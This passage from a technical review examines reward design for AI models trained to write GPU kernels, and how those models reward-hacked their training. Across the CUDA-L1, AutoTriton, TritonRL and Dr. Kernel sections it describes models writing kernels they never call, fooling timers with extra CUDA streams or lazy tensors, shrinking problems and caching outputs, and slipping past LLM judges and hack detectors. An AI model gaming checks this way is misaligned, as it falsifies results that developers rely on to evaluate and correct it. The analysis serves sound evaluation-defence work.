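This would help with lazy optimization when a more thorough kernel is much faster. It wouldn't stop the model from writing a kernel it never calls, and on some tasks it could make that exploit more attractive. On Level 1, AutoTriton's median speedup was 0.69×, even with ten attempts per task. Under Kevin's formula, a real kernel at that speed scores 0.99, while a PyTorch program with an unused kernel scores about 1.30. AutoTriton's own formula gives both the same score. A runtime reward scores real kernels higher only when they run faster than PyTorch, and an 8-billion-parameter model often can't write one that does when PyTorch's version of the operation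 is already well tuned.

A check on what the program does when it runs can catch an uncalled kernel. *DRTriton* (Guo, Lin and Yang, 2026) keeps the rule about the @triton.jit marker and adds such a check. Its evaluation program replaces each Triton kernel with one that does nothing. If the output is still correct, the program never needed the kernel. This catches the empty kernel but not the lazy one, because replacing a ReLU kernel with one that does nothing makes the output wrong, which shows that the original kernel was in use. *DRTriton* also rewards speed, but only to weight each correct answer relative to the other correct answers to the same task.

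### What the team released

The team offers AutoTriton's weights on Hugging Face, through its account ai9stars, under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the model's page refers readers to GitHub for the code and training scripts. The page also lists KernelBench and TritonBench as training datasets, probably by mistake, since the paper uses both only for evaluation. But benchmark tasks could still have entered the training data, because the team collected its PyTorch code from GitHub and Hugging Face, where the benchmarks are also available, and the paper mentions no step to remove those tasks.

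## CUDA-L1: measured speedup, false timings and clipped rewards

CUDA-L1 came out in July 2025, the same month as AutoTriton, with nearly the opposite reward. As long as the output is correct, only speed counts:

- correct code: reward = reference time / kernel time
- anything else: reward = 0

The Li and colleagues behind CUDA-L1 are a different group from those behind AutoTriton. The CUDA-L1 group first published as DeepReinforce, but the November 2026 revision of its paper uses the name Ornith Team.

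This is Kevin's formula without the 0.3 bonus or the ban on PyTorch's ready-made functions, so an answer doesn't need to contain a kernel. On their blog, Li and colleagues present a task that multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. The reference builds the full 4,096 × 4,096 diagonal matrix, which is almost entirely zeros, and multiplies it out. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix only rescales the other matrix's rows, and the model replaced the multiplication with one line of PyTorch that does the rescaling directly and runs 64 times as fast. This is a useful optimization, but AutoTriton's check would have given it zero because it contains no Triton.

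### Three stages of training

The first stage fine-tunes a language model on existing CUDA code and variations of it. In the second, the model writes its own code, a program tests it, and the model trains on the attempts that pass. This amounts to a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, which is AutoTriton's formula without the Triton check.

Only the third stage, which uses GRPO, optimizes for speed. Each prompt contains two earlier kernels for the same task with their measured speedups. The model has to explain which is faster and why, outline a better design, and then write it. The team calls this contrastive reinforcement learning.

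Li and colleagues tested what each part contributed on KernelBench's 250 tasks:

| Training | Tasks with correct code | Tasks faster than PyTorch | Mean speedup | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 240 | 56 | 1.14× | 1.00× |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 247 | 165 | 1.36× | 1.09× |
| Stages 1 and 2, then GRPO without earlier kernels | 247 | 221 | 2.41× | 1.33× |
| All three, earlier kernels chosen at random | 241 | 206 | 2.14× | 1.21× |
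| All three, earlier kernels chosen by score | 249 | 240 | 3.12× | 1.42× |

Stage 2 did not reward speed, but it nearly tripled the number of tasks with answers faster than PyTorch. About half of the stage 1 answers ran at between 0.96× and 1.00× PyTorch's speed, so a gain of a few percent was enough to make many of them faster than PyTorch.

The first two stages may also be why CUDA-L1 could do without a correctness bonus, since they gave it correct code for 247 tasks before it started to optimize for speed. Kevin's reward, by contrast, levelled off when Baronio and colleagues removed the bonus from its formula.

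Including earlier kernels in the prompt helped only when the team chose them by score, and random ones gave worse results than none. Well-chosen kernels helped even without further training. DeepSeek-R1 beat PyTorch on 22 tasks with five independent attempts at each, and on 181 when its prompt included the best earlier kernels.

### Half an hour of timing per kernel

With speed as the whole reward, timing errors go straight into training, and GRPO magnifies them. If 15 attempts measure 1.00× and the sixteenth measures 1.01× by luck, the lucky one gets an advantage of √15, as large as if it had run at 10×. Li and colleagues found that identical code gave noticeably different times from run to run, so they built an elaborate procedure:

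1. Each kernel gets a GPU to itself, because other jobs on the same chip disturb the timing.
2. In every round, the evaluation program runs both the reference and the kernel, in random order, so that neither always benefits from a chip that the other has warmed up. The ratio of the two times is one measurement.
3. The rounds continue for 30 minutes, which gives between tens of thousands and a million measurements.
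4. The program sorts the measurements into seven buckets and averages each bucket. If the variance between the seven averages exceeds 0.005, it discards the result.
5. The median of the seven averages becomes the speedup.
6. The program rounds the speedup to two decimals, towards 1. For example, 1.118 becomes 1.11 and 0.992 becomes 1.00.
7. If the speedup is above 3, or more than twice the previous best, a second GPU of the same type repeats the measurement. The two results have to agree to within 10%.

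Spending half an hour on each of the about 20,000 kernels that Kevin's final run produced would have taken 10,000 hours of GPU time. The variance limit is also a fixed number, so it is stricter for fast kernels. A variance of 0.005 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is 7% of a 1× speedup but only 0.7% of a 10× one.

The larger weakness is that every step deals only with random error. Averaging, medians and a second GPU help when a measurement is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the code makes the timer stop early, the time is wrong by a similar amount in every round, in all seven buckets and on the second GPU, so a false 18× speedup can pass all seven steps.

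Comparing measured times with the hardware's limits can catch some of these errors. Stanford Scaling Intelligence gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 can do roughly a thousand trillion per second at the precision used, so a measured time much below 0.14 milliseconds can't be right. The limit must be based on the work needed to produce the required result, rather than the steps in the reference. The diagonal-matrix reference also performs about 137 billion operations, but the model's legitimate shortcut needs only 17 million.

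### Four ways to falsify the speedup

The most damaging exploit used CUDA streams. KernelBench timed a kernel by placing markers in the GPU's main stream before and after the work. The model's code opened a second stream and ran the computation there. This left the main stream nearly empty, so the GPU reached the second marker almost immediately, while the computation was still running. The output was correct by the time the evaluation program checked it, so only the measured time was false.

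Li and colleagues found this exploit in 82 of 250 kernels, and it raised the overall speedup to 18×. If the other 168 kernels averaged about 3×, the 82 must have averaged nearly 50×.

*CUDA-L1* fixes the timer by making the main stream wait for all the others before it records the second marker. Code may still use additional streams, which is sensible because running independent operations in parallel is a real optimization. But the fix as published works only if the evaluation program knows which streams the code has opened. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later benchmark whose developers encountered the same exploit, disables multiple streams.

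Waiting for streams doesn't help when the code hasn't yet given the GPU any work. *SOL-ExecBench* describes agents that exploited this through lazy evaluation. Their code returned an object that passed for a finished tensor (PyTorch's array of numbers) but didn't calculate its values until the test compared it with the reference's output, after the timer had stopped. The output was correct, but the measured time left out the calculation. The benchmark now accepts only ordinary tensors that already contain their values.

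CUDA-L1 also learned to make the problem smaller. Each KernelBench task fixes settings such as the batch size and input dimensions, and some of the generated code lowered them. The timer worked properly, but the two times were for different computations, so their ratio wasn't a speedup. An output of the wrong size should fail the correctness test, but the evaluation program presumably took some settings from the generated code, since the sample answers on the team's blog repeat them at the end. The training prompt forbids changing these settings, but reading them only from the task would be more reliable.

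Finally, the model wrote code that saved each output under the memory address of its input. When another input arrived at that address, the code returned the saved output instead of computing a new one. A timing loop that reruns the same input therefore measures little more than a lookup.

A new input can also be stored at an earlier input's address, and then the saved output is wrong. The correctness test should catch this, but it allows a small difference at each position. Li and colleagues found a few cases in which the old output was close enough to pass, so both the timing and the correctness result were false. This is most likely when the output hardly depends on the input, as with an average over many random numbers.

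The prompt also forbids caching. The team concedes that prompt instructions weren't enough to stop the stream exploit, and there is no obvious reason they would work better against caching. Using fresh inputs in the timing loop and checking the outputs of the timed runs for correctness would remove most of the benefit of caching.

### A checking model and a database of hacks

Besides repairing the timer, the team tried to catch exploits it hadn't anticipated. Whenever the reward jumped, it had DeepSeek-R1 check whether the code was a hack. The evaluation program supplied the model with the three most similar cases from a database of known hacks, to which the team added each new one it found. Li and colleagues say on their blog that the database contains more than 500 patterns and improved detection accuracy by 25%.

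DeepSeek-R1 caught only a little over 60% of hacks, and it read the code only after a jump in score. A hack with a modest gain may therefore never trigger a check. Once an undetected hack has set the record for a task, another hack with the same score won't trigger one either.

Li and colleagues don't say how much reward flagged code received. They mention "additional dampening" for suspicious high rewards, which suggests that they reduced the reward rather than setting it to zero. If a hack is the only success in its group, normalization cancels that reduction.

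Giving a caught hack zero reward would work better, but training would discourage the hack only if the group also contained an honest success. Suppose a hack is the only attempt in a group of 16 that passes the tests, and the checking model catches 60% of such hacks. When it catches one, all 16 rewards are zero and the model being trained learns nothing from the group. When it misses one, the hack gets an advantage of 3.87. The hack's advantage is therefore never negative and averages about +1.5.

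A hack that escapes detection can also spread through the prompts. The third stage stores successful kernels in a database, groups them into buckets by score, and draws two different buckets to supply the examples for the next prompt. Li and colleagues choose the buckets with this formula, where s is a bucket's average score and τ is a temperature that controls how strongly high scores are favoured:

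probability of bucket i = exp((sᵢ − mean) / τ) / sum over all buckets j of exp((sⱼ − mean) / τ)

Subtracting the mean doesn't keep large scores from dominating the selection, although CUDA-L1 says it does. It multiplies every term in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. If three buckets have average speedups of 1×, 2× and 18×, and the last contains hacks, the first draw picks the hacks almost every time with τ = 1 and still 93% of the time with τ = 5. The prompt then presents a hack as the best known solution and tells the model to work out why it is so fast.

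Such a list of defences is hard to complete. Wafer, a start-up that tests AI-written kernels, reused a defence module from the team's next project, CUDA-L2, and found that it missed kernels that requested more of the chip's fast shared memory than was available. Wafer needed a check for results that change from run to run to catch them.

### What the clip at 1.5 limits

The last defence is meant to limit the damage from any hack that gets through. The trainer standardizes each reward and then clips it:

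standardized reward = (reward − μ) / σ

smoothed reward = standardized reward, limited to the range from −1.5 to 1.5

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. According to a blog post by Li and colleagues, they are rolling statistics that the trainer updates every 100 iterations.

The formula limits the reward to 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the speedup at which the reward stops increasing changes during training. With μ = 1.2 and σ = 0.5, that speedup is 1.95×, and with the same mean and σ = 2, it is 4.2×. The team justifies the number 1.5 by saying that a 1.5× speedup over PyTorch is already a significant achievement, but the formula doesn't set the limit at a 1.5× speedup.

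Hacks raise the clipping threshold because their false speedups increase the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) used to set it. Suppose that 5% of recent kernels appear to run at 48× and the rest run at 1.2×. Then μ is 3.5, σ is 10.2, and clipping starts at about 19×, so an 18× hack is not clipped. Legitimate kernels at 1.2× and 2× get standardized rewards of −0.23 and −0.15, which are almost the same.

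The order of operations also matters, because normalizing the rewards can undo the smoothing. Li and colleagues describe smoothing the rewards first and then normalizing them within each group, as GRPO usually does. If one attempt succeeds and the other 15 fail in the same way, GRPO gives the successful attempt an advantage of √15 with or without clipping, as long as the two rewards still differ after clipping.

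The clip has more effect in a mixed group. Take the group from the Kevin example, with eight correct kernels at 1×, seven failures and one kernel that appears to run at 18×, and let μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. The advantages are:

| Procedure | Lone success among 15 failures | 18× kernel in the mixed group | Each of the eight 1× kernels | Each of the seven failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group normalization only | 3.87 | 3.85 | −0.15 | −0.38 |
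| Clip, then group normalization | 3.87 | 2.29 | +0.63 | −1.04 |
| Group normalization, then clip | 1.50 | 1.50 | −0.15 | −0.38 |

Neither clipping order handles both groups well. In this group, clipping first cuts the outlier's advantage by 40%, and training reinforces the eight ordinary kernels instead of discouraging them. Clipping last would limit the outlier more and would also restrain a lone hack, but it would leave the ordinary kernels with a negative advantage.

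The lower limit can give a correct but very slow kernel the same reward as code that doesn't compile. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, any speedup below 0.25× gets −1.5, and so does a failure. Kevin's bonus was meant to solve this problem.

### From 17.7× to 3.12×

The stream exploit almost certainly inflated the mean speedup that the team first published. Hugging Face still displays an older abstract in which Li and colleagues report a mean speedup of 17.7× on an A100, the GPU they trained on, and a maximum of 449×. The revised paper gives a mean of 3.12×, a median of 1.42× and a maximum of 120×. It also attributes an overall speedup of 18×, close to the original mean, to the 82 kernels that used the exploit.

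The revision lowered the results on every GPU for which the team reports both figures:

| GPU | Mean speedup, older abstract | Mean speedup, revised | Median speedup, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 17.7× | 3.12× | 1.42× |
| H100 | 17.8× | 3.85× | 1.32× |
| RTX 3090 | 19.0× | 2.51× | 1.18× |
| L40 | 16.5× | 3.13× | 1.31× |
| H20 | 13.9× | 2.38× | 1.34× |

A timing loophole transfers between chips at least as easily as a good kernel does, so the consistency of the old figures was not good evidence that the kernels worked well on many chips.

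Outsiders found many of the faults. A commenter on the Hugging Face page for the paper by Li and colleagues reported the findings of a group that had tested the kernels independently. The group found timings that excluded additional streams, results cached during the warm-up runs, and answers that only called PyTorch. It also objected to the baselines. Many kernels got their speed from CUDA graphs, a standard feature that records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it with little overhead, or from PyTorch settings that the reference could have used too. When the commenter removed these advantages on five randomly chosen tasks, the speedup was below 1.5× on all of them.

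Five tasks are very few, but the complaint about baselines is valid. An example on the blog by Li and colleagues supports it. The model achieved a 3.4× speedup on an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes sequences, by using CUDA graphs and two memory optimizations. Without CUDA graphs, the memory optimizations gave no speedup.

The team replied that it had fixed the synchronization and added stronger baselines. For one baseline, it had Claude 4 rewrite the reference code to use CUDA graphs as well. Against that code, the median speedup falls to 1.20×, and CUDA-L1's code is faster on 147 of 229 tasks (64%). Against torch.compile, the median is 1.72×, higher than against eager mode, probably because compilation slows many of the short tasks. The comparison with CUDA graphs is more informative because it gives both sides the feature that much of CUDA-L1's code depends on.

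The revised means also depend heavily on a few tasks. The 120× result comes from a task that performs a three-dimensional convolution and a normalization, caps each value at zero, and then replaces negative values with zero. The result is always zero, and the model's code skips the computation and returns zeros. This output is correct and the fault lies with the benchmark, but the program has no practical use. Without this task and the diagonal-matrix task, the A100 mean drops from 3.12× to about 2.4×.

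On the H100, one kernel has a speedup of 368×. Without it, the mean falls from 3.85× to 2.39×, exactly the H100 figure in the team's Hugging Face summary, so this kernel may explain why the two figures differ. The median is a much better guide to the model's speedup on a typical task.

Li and colleagues used KernelBench's 250 tasks for reinforcement learning and reported all these results on the same 250, whereas the Kevin team kept its evaluation tasks separate. CUDA-L1's scores are therefore closer to the outcome of a long search, in which the system had many tries at each task and could study its own best earlier answers. Such a search can still be useful for getting fast code for those particular tasks. But the scores are poor evidence for the abstract's claim that the model "extend[s] the acquired reasoning abilities" to new kernels. Testing that claim would require tasks that CUDA-L1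 had never seen.

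## TritonRL: a validity check, a cap at 2× and separate rewards for plan and code

In October 2025, three months after AutoTriton, Woo and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon Web Services published TritonRL, another 8-billion-parameter model that writes Triton kernels. They changed AutoTriton's reward formula by making it much harder for a model to pass off a PyTorch program as a Triton kernel and by adding a reward for speed.

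The speed reward covers only the chain of thought, which the team calls the plan. The code has its own reward:

- reward for the code = validity × correctness
- reward for the plan = validity × speedup, with the speedup capped at 2

Validity and correctness are each 1 or 0, and an incorrect kernel has a speedup of 0. The cap comes from the February 2026 revision of the paper, and the formula in the first version has none. The first version also defines speedup as the kernel's time divided by the reference's, which would reward slow kernels and is presumably a misprint.

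### Three checks for validity

The first check is AutoTriton's rule that the code must contain the @triton.jit marker. The second, also rule-based, is a linter that confirms the program calls its kernels and flags code that relies on PyTorch's ready-made modules. AutoTriton's empty, uncalled kernel passes the first check but fails the second.

Code that gets through both goes to a judge, the language model Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which compares it with the task. The judge's prompt lists five requirements:

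1. The code may not use PyTorch's own version of an operation that it is supposed to implement, such as matrix multiplication, convolution or softmax.
2. The kernel must do more than copy its input, add zero or multiply by one.
3. It may not skip a necessary part of the computation, such as the variance in a layer normalization.
4. It must address a known performance bottleneck.
5. It must make efficient use of the GPU's parallelism.

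If the code fails any of the three checks, the plan and the code both get zero.

Woo and colleagues give several examples of invalid code. In one, PyTorch performs a three-dimensional convolution and the Triton kernel only adds the bias. In another, from a graph neural network task, the model wrote real Triton kernels for two linear transformations but used PyTorch's bmm function for the multiplication between them. A linter catches this only if bmm is on its list of forbidden names, whereas a judge can recognize a matrix multiplication under any name.

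These checks reverse the incentive in AutoTriton's formula. In the earlier example of a convolution followed by a ReLU, that formula gives an average reward of 0.30 for writing both in Triton, 0.80 for writing only the ReLU and 0.99 for leaving everything to PyTorch. Provided the checks work, TritonRL's code reward gives 0.30 for writing both in Triton and 0 for the other two options.

### Speed for the plan, correctness for the code

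If a valid, correct kernel runs at half PyTorch's speed (0.5×), TritonRL gives its code tokens a reward of 1 and its plan tokens 0.5. Kevin's formula would give every token 0.8.

Woo and colleagues reason that the plan determines the optimization strategy and the code only implements it. If the code faithfully implements a slow plan, the slowness comes from the plan, and lowering the code's reward would discourage correct Triton programming.

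The difference shows up when the other attempts are faster. The paper defines the advantage as the reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose that a group of 16 contains eight valid, correct kernels at 1.5×, one at 0.5× and seven failures. The slow kernel then gets these advantages:

| Reward | Plan tokens | Code tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TritonRL's split | −0.28 | +0.44 |
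| Correctness alone | +0.44 | +0.44 |
| Half correctness, half speedup | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Kevin's weights | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Speedup alone | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Only separate rewards for plan and code discourage the slow plan while reinforcing the correct code. They also limit the damage from a false timing. In the Kevin example of eight ordinary kernels and an apparent 18× outlier, all nine get the same code advantage of +0.44. The cap reduces the outlier's plan reward to 2, so the eight ordinary plans get an advantage of +0.38 instead of −0.63.

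The drawback of the cap is that the reward doesn't distinguish a 2× kernel from a much faster one. The revised paper highlights three kernels with speedups of 3×, 4× and 11×, all of which would earn the same plan reward as a 2× kernel. The 11× kernel solves the diagonal-matrix task on which CUDA-L1 reached 64×.

The neat division between plan and code is doubtful, though. Much of a kernel's speed depends on details such as block sizes and the order of memory accesses, which the model may choose only when it writes the code. If two answers share a plan but one implements it inefficiently, the code tokens get the same reward in both.

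The split also doesn't solve one of the problems that motivated it. Woo and colleagues object that a single reward penalizes a promising plan when the code has a bug. Under their own formula, a promising plan with buggy code still gets zero, because a kernel with wrong output has no speedup. A separate setting protects the plan by multiplying its part of the training objective by 0.1, so the model's planning changes slowly while it learns to write working code.

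### How much the split helped

To test the split, Woo and colleagues trained other versions with a single reward for all tokens:

reward = validity × (β × correctness + (1 − β) × speedup)

AutoTriton's formula corresponds to β = 1, and Kevin's weights of 0.3 and 1 correspond to β = 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23.

In the revised paper, training with separate rewards for plan and code produced a correct kernel within ten tries on 78% of Level 1 tasks, with a fast_1 of 36% and a fast_2 of 13%. Training with mixed rewards produced correct kernels on 65–75% of tasks. Rewarding speedup alone gave the highest fast_2, at 15%.

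Level 1 has 100 tasks, so the split beat the best mixture by three tasks and lost to speedup alone on fast_2 by two. Those differences are too small to be conclusive. The 13-task lead over the worst mixture is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that separate rewards caused the gain, because the plan's weight of 0.1 also changed.

The first version of the paper varied that weight. Its scores are much lower (fast_1 was only 5% for the main model), so they aren't comparable with the revised ones, but they are comparable with each other:

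| Training reward, first version | Level 1 tasks correct | Faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Split, plan weight 0 | 37 | 3 |
| Split, plan weight 0.1 | 56 | 5 |
| Split, plan weight 0.3 | 55 | 1 |
| Split, plan weight 0.5 | 48 | 2 |
| Split, plan weight 1 | 33 | 2 |
| Single reward, speedup alone | 47 | 3 |
| Single reward, β = 0.3 | 38 | 2 |
| Single reward, β = 0.5 | 43 | 3 |
| Single reward, β = 0.7 | 40 | 1 |
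| Single reward, correctness alone | 38 | 2 |

With the plan at full weight, splitting the reward did worse than every setup that used a single reward for both plan and code. It did better only when the plan's weight was lower, but not zero. This suggests that lowering the plan's weight mattered more than giving it a different reward. A table in an appendix to the revised paper also supports this, showing 78% correctness with and without the split, although the accompanying text credits the split with a gain.

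The results for the single rewards also indicate how noisy the scores are. Correctness went from 38 to 43 to 40 as β rose from 0.3 to 0.7, and training on correctness alone produced fewer correct kernels than training on speedup alone. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so a gap of about five tasks between two runs probably means little.

The split also changes how much each token counts. With a single reward, the trainer averages over all the tokens in an answer. With the split, it averages over the plan's tokens and the code's tokens separately. In an answer with 9,000 tokens of plan and 1,000 of code, a single reward gives each token a weight of 1/10,000. The split gives each code token 1/1,000 and, after the factor of 0.1, each plan token 1/90,000, so a code token counts 90 times as much as a plan token. This extra weight on the code could raise correctness even if both parts received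 the same reward. A fair test of the split would keep these token weights, change only the rewards, and repeat each run several times.

### AutoTriton's scores under the stricter check

Woo and colleagues also used the validity check to re-evaluate AutoTriton's released model. The table gives the share of tasks solved within ten tries in the revised paper:

| Model | Level 1, tests only | Level 1, tests and validity | Level 2, tests only | Level 2, tests and validity |
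|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| TritonRL | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |

AutoTriton leads at both levels when programs only have to pass the tests, but TritonRL leads at both when the code must also be valid. Almost all of the programs behind AutoTriton's 94% on fusion tasks evidently left some required operation to PyTorch.

Calling all of this cheating would be unfair, because the evaluation prompt keeps KernelBench's rule that models may leave some operations to PyTorch, and the judge forbids this. Models not trained on AutoTriton's reward did much the same. In the first version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 60% to 12% on Level 2, and the general-purpose Qwen3-14B fell from 65% to 1%.

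But AutoTriton's training probably made the habit stronger. On Level 1, Woo and colleagues found more of these invalid answers from AutoTriton than from its base model. Its reward accepted them, and the model may also have learned them from its fine-tuning data, where code from torch.compile often combines a Triton kernel for the light operations with a library call for the convolution. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with compiler-generated training code, which often depends on the compiler's internal libraries. KernelLLM, a model fine-tuned on such code, produced no valid answer to any Level 2 task in the first version's evaluation.

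The TritonRL team avoided this source of bad habits by taking only the PyTorch programs, about 11,600 of them, from KernelBook, a dataset that pairs such programs with compiler-generated Triton code. DeepSeek-R1 wrote five new solutions for each program, and the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these before starting reinforcement learning.

AutoTriton's results also depend on how a hack is defined. Liu and colleagues tested it with a check that requires only that a program run at least one Triton kernel. Under that check, 30.6% of its Level 2 answers were correct and faster than PyTorch, compared with 0% of tasks under TritonRL's check. The two evaluations used different GPUs and numbers of turns, but TritonRL's stricter definition is probably the main reason for the gap. For example, a program that runs the ReLU in Triton and the convolution in PyTorch passes Liu and colleagues' check but fails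 TritonRL's.

### What the judge may get wrong

Liu and colleagues call TritonRL's judge imprecise and argue for checks that run the code. They don't measure how often the judge is wrong, and Woo and colleagues don't give an error rate either. This is a serious gap because even small error rates can matter a lot on hard tasks. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a fusion task are real, correct kernels and 40% are PyTorch fallbacks that pass the tests. If the checks miss one fallback in 20, then 2% of attempts are rewarded fallbacks, twice as many as the real kernels.

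The best available evidence on judges of this kind is indirect. In *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 examined 453 CUDA kernels that ran faster than PyTorch and had already passed stricter correctness tests. Claude flagged 14 and GPT-5.5 flagged 40, but they agreed on only six. A manual review found that two of those six were legitimate. Both had fixed a loop's length to match the size given in the task, which is a standard optimization.

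TritonRL's judge has an easier task in one respect, since a call to a PyTorch convolution is visible in the source code. Real hacks were also rare among the 453 kernels, so a large share of the flags were bound to be false alarms. Still, both judges were newer models than Qwen3-235B-Instruct, and they usually flagged different kernels as suspicious despite having the same prompt.

Some of the disagreement comes from vague standards. GPT-5.5 flagged kernels for the triplet margin loss, a function used to train models to compare items, because they left out a tiny constant that PyTorch adds for numerical stability. Zhang and colleagues considered this an arguable correctness issue rather than a deliberate exploit. The 4× kernel in TritonRL's appendix computes the same loss and also omits the constant. TritonRL's third requirement forbids skipping a necessary part of the computation, but whether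 this constant is necessary is left to the judge.

The last two requirements are even vaguer because they concern the kernel's quality. A correct kernel that uses the GPU's parallelism badly should get a low speed reward, but a judge that applies the fifth rule strictly would declare it invalid and also give its code a reward of zero. The fourth rule could exclude any kernel for a plain ReLU, which is one of the Level 1 tasks. The judge can't have been that strict, because in the first version's evaluation TritonRL produced at least one valid answer for 99 of the 100 Level 1 tasks.

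Like Kevin's ban on PyTorch operators, the judge's first rule rejects some good programs. Liu and colleagues give an example written by their own model, where Triton kernels account for 86% of the GPU time and PyTorch runs a convolution.

The team also used the same kind of check for training and evaluation, so if TritonRL learned to write code that the judge wrongly accepts, that code would count as a success in both. The small drop from 81% to 78% on Level 1 shows that the model's code passes the judge it trained with, but an independent judge or a human reviewer would provide better evidence that its kernels are real.

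Replacing the judge with a runtime check would still miss some hacks. Tehrani and colleagues at the kernel-optimization company Makora found programs that ran a Triton kernel to add zeros to a tensor, and others that computed a result in Triton and then ignored it. Both would pass a check that only tests whether a kernel runs. Their solution resembles TritonRL's. A program first confirms that the code can reach a kernel, and GPT-5 then looks for known and new types of hack.

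### Why fusion tasks gave so little reward

TritonRL scores 23% on Level 2, far below its 78% on Level 1. A valid answer must implement every operation in Triton, including the convolution or matrix multiplication that most models leave to PyTorch, and it earns nothing unless the whole program is correct.

In the first version's evaluation, TritonRL had ten tries at each of the 100 Level 2 tasks. It produced a valid answer for 69 tasks, one that also compiled for 29, and one that was both valid and correct for seven. None of them beat PyTorch. Credit for compiling would have given the model something to learn from on more of these tasks, but it carries the risk, which the Kevin team found, of producing kernels that compile and do little else.

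More training on fusion tasks didn't help. Woo and colleagues trained three models. The one trained only on single operations solved seven Level 2 tasks, the one trained only on fusion tasks solved six, and the one trained on an equal mixture solved eight. Fine-tuning alone had already reached six. The team attributes the lack of improvement to sparse rewards.

Tehrani and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning for kernels in general. When they trained smaller open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the reward soon stopped rising, so they started from GPT-5, which already solved 43.7% of their tasks on the first attempt.

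The revised paper's 23% is a clear improvement on 7%, but some of the gain may come from changes in the evaluation. AutoTriton's score on the Level 2 tests also rose between the two versions, from 76% to 94%, even though its developers had released the model before either version. At 23%, most fusion tasks still yield no rewarded answer in ten tries.

TritonRL also kept falling back on PyTorch. It passed the tests on 77% of Level 2 tasks but gave a valid solution to only 23%, so on 54 tasks every passing answer broke the validity rules. A reward of zero discourages a fallback only when the same group contains a real success, as was also true of the hacks that CUDA-L1's checking model caught. On most Level 2 tasks, TritonRL produced no real success in ten tries.

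## Dr. Kernel: a launch check, a cap at 3× and a reward for share of runtime

In February 2026, four months after TritonRL, Liu and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, TikTok and two other universities published Dr. Kernel, a pair of Triton-writing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. TritonRL relies on a language model to judge whether a kernel is real. Dr. Kernel's evaluation program runs the code and records what the GPU does. The first version of its reward formula was:

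- correct kernel: reward = 1 + speedup over PyTorch, with the speedup capped at 3
- anything else: reward = 0

A correct kernel scores 1.5 at half PyTorch's speed, 2 at the same speed and at most 4.

Dr. Kernel uses a bonus of 1, and Baronio and colleagues saw Kevin's reward level off and then fall with a bonus of that size. Together with the cap, the bonus limits how much a model can gain by attempting riskier kernels. A safe kernel at PyTorch's speed scores 2 and the best possible kernel scores 4, so an ambitious kernel has to work at least half as often as the safe one to match its average score, however fast it is.

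Kevin had only one attempt per task in those runs, though, and Dr. Kernel has three turns. Each turn's total is its own score plus all later scores, without a discount, so the total for a failed first turn can still be high if it leads to good kernels in the next two. In Kevin's training, early turns benefited from having more scores to add up. Dr. Kernel's trainer avoids this by comparing first turns only with other first turns on the same task. When the team removed the credit for later turns, the first-turn kernels became much worse.

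An attempt's advantage is its total minus the average of the other attempts' totals. In the Kevin example with the apparent 18× outlier, each of the eight ordinary kernels gets a final-turn advantage of +0.80 with the cap and would get −0.20 without it.

Leaving an attempt's own score out of the average also corrects a bias. Liu and colleagues show that including it shrinks the expected update by a factor of 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of attempts. With 16 attempts, the correction makes each advantage only 7% larger, which seems too small to explain why training with the usual GRPO average levelled off after about 200 steps and did worse in every turn. The correction is larger when some attempts end early, reaching 33% with four left, but part of the gap may be due to chance.

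### Recording which kernels run

Dr. Kernel's evaluation environment, KernelGYM, hooks into the routine that launches Triton kernels and records each one that runs. If none runs, the answer counts as incorrect and scores zero. This catches kernels that are never called, as seen in AutoTriton, without interpreting the source code.

KernelGYM runs the code in both PyTorch's training mode and its evaluation mode because one exploit depended on the difference. PyTorch has two modes because some layers behave differently while a network is learning, and a new program starts in training mode. The layer normalization answer with the uncalled kernel also skipped the real computation in training mode, which inflated the measured speedup.

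KernelGYM now times the code in both training and evaluation modes and marks it incorrect if it runs no Triton kernel in either. Read literally, this rule would let a program run its kernel in evaluation mode and skip it in training mode. Requiring a kernel in both modes would be safer.

Without the launch check, training stalled after about 50 steps. The team tested every version of the model with the check on, so the model trained without it had stopped getting better at writing real kernels, though its training reward may well have kept rising.

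With the launch check, the share of hacks among the 14B model's Level 2 answers fell from about 20% to about 3% during training. On Level 1, the share was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton. These rates come from the same check used in training, so they exclude any hacks it misses.

One such hack is a kernel that runs but does nothing useful, like those Makora found. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a coding model whose training was largely managed by an AI agent. Some of the model's answers launched a kernel that only copied its input to the output, so the agent added a separate test for copying.

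### Faster than PyTorch, but barely

Lazy optimization passes the launch check because the kernel for the trivial operation does run. After the team blocked uncalled kernels, fast_1 on Level 2 rose steadily during training, but fast_1.2 levelled off near step 100. The model was producing more and more kernels that beat PyTorch by a few percent.

In one of these lazy answers, the model wrote a Triton kernel for a summation and left everything else to PyTorch. KernelGYM's profiler, which measures how long each operation takes, showed that the kernel took up 0.014% of the program's GPU time. In a well-fused answer to another task, the generated kernels took up 86.15%.

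Lazy answers rarely reach 1.2× because the operations they replace take up too little of the runtime. If an operation takes 5% of the reference's runtime, replacing it with a kernel that takes no time gives a speedup of 1/0.95, or about 1.05×. A speedup of 1.2× requires saving a sixth of the runtime, so the replaced operations must together take at least that much.

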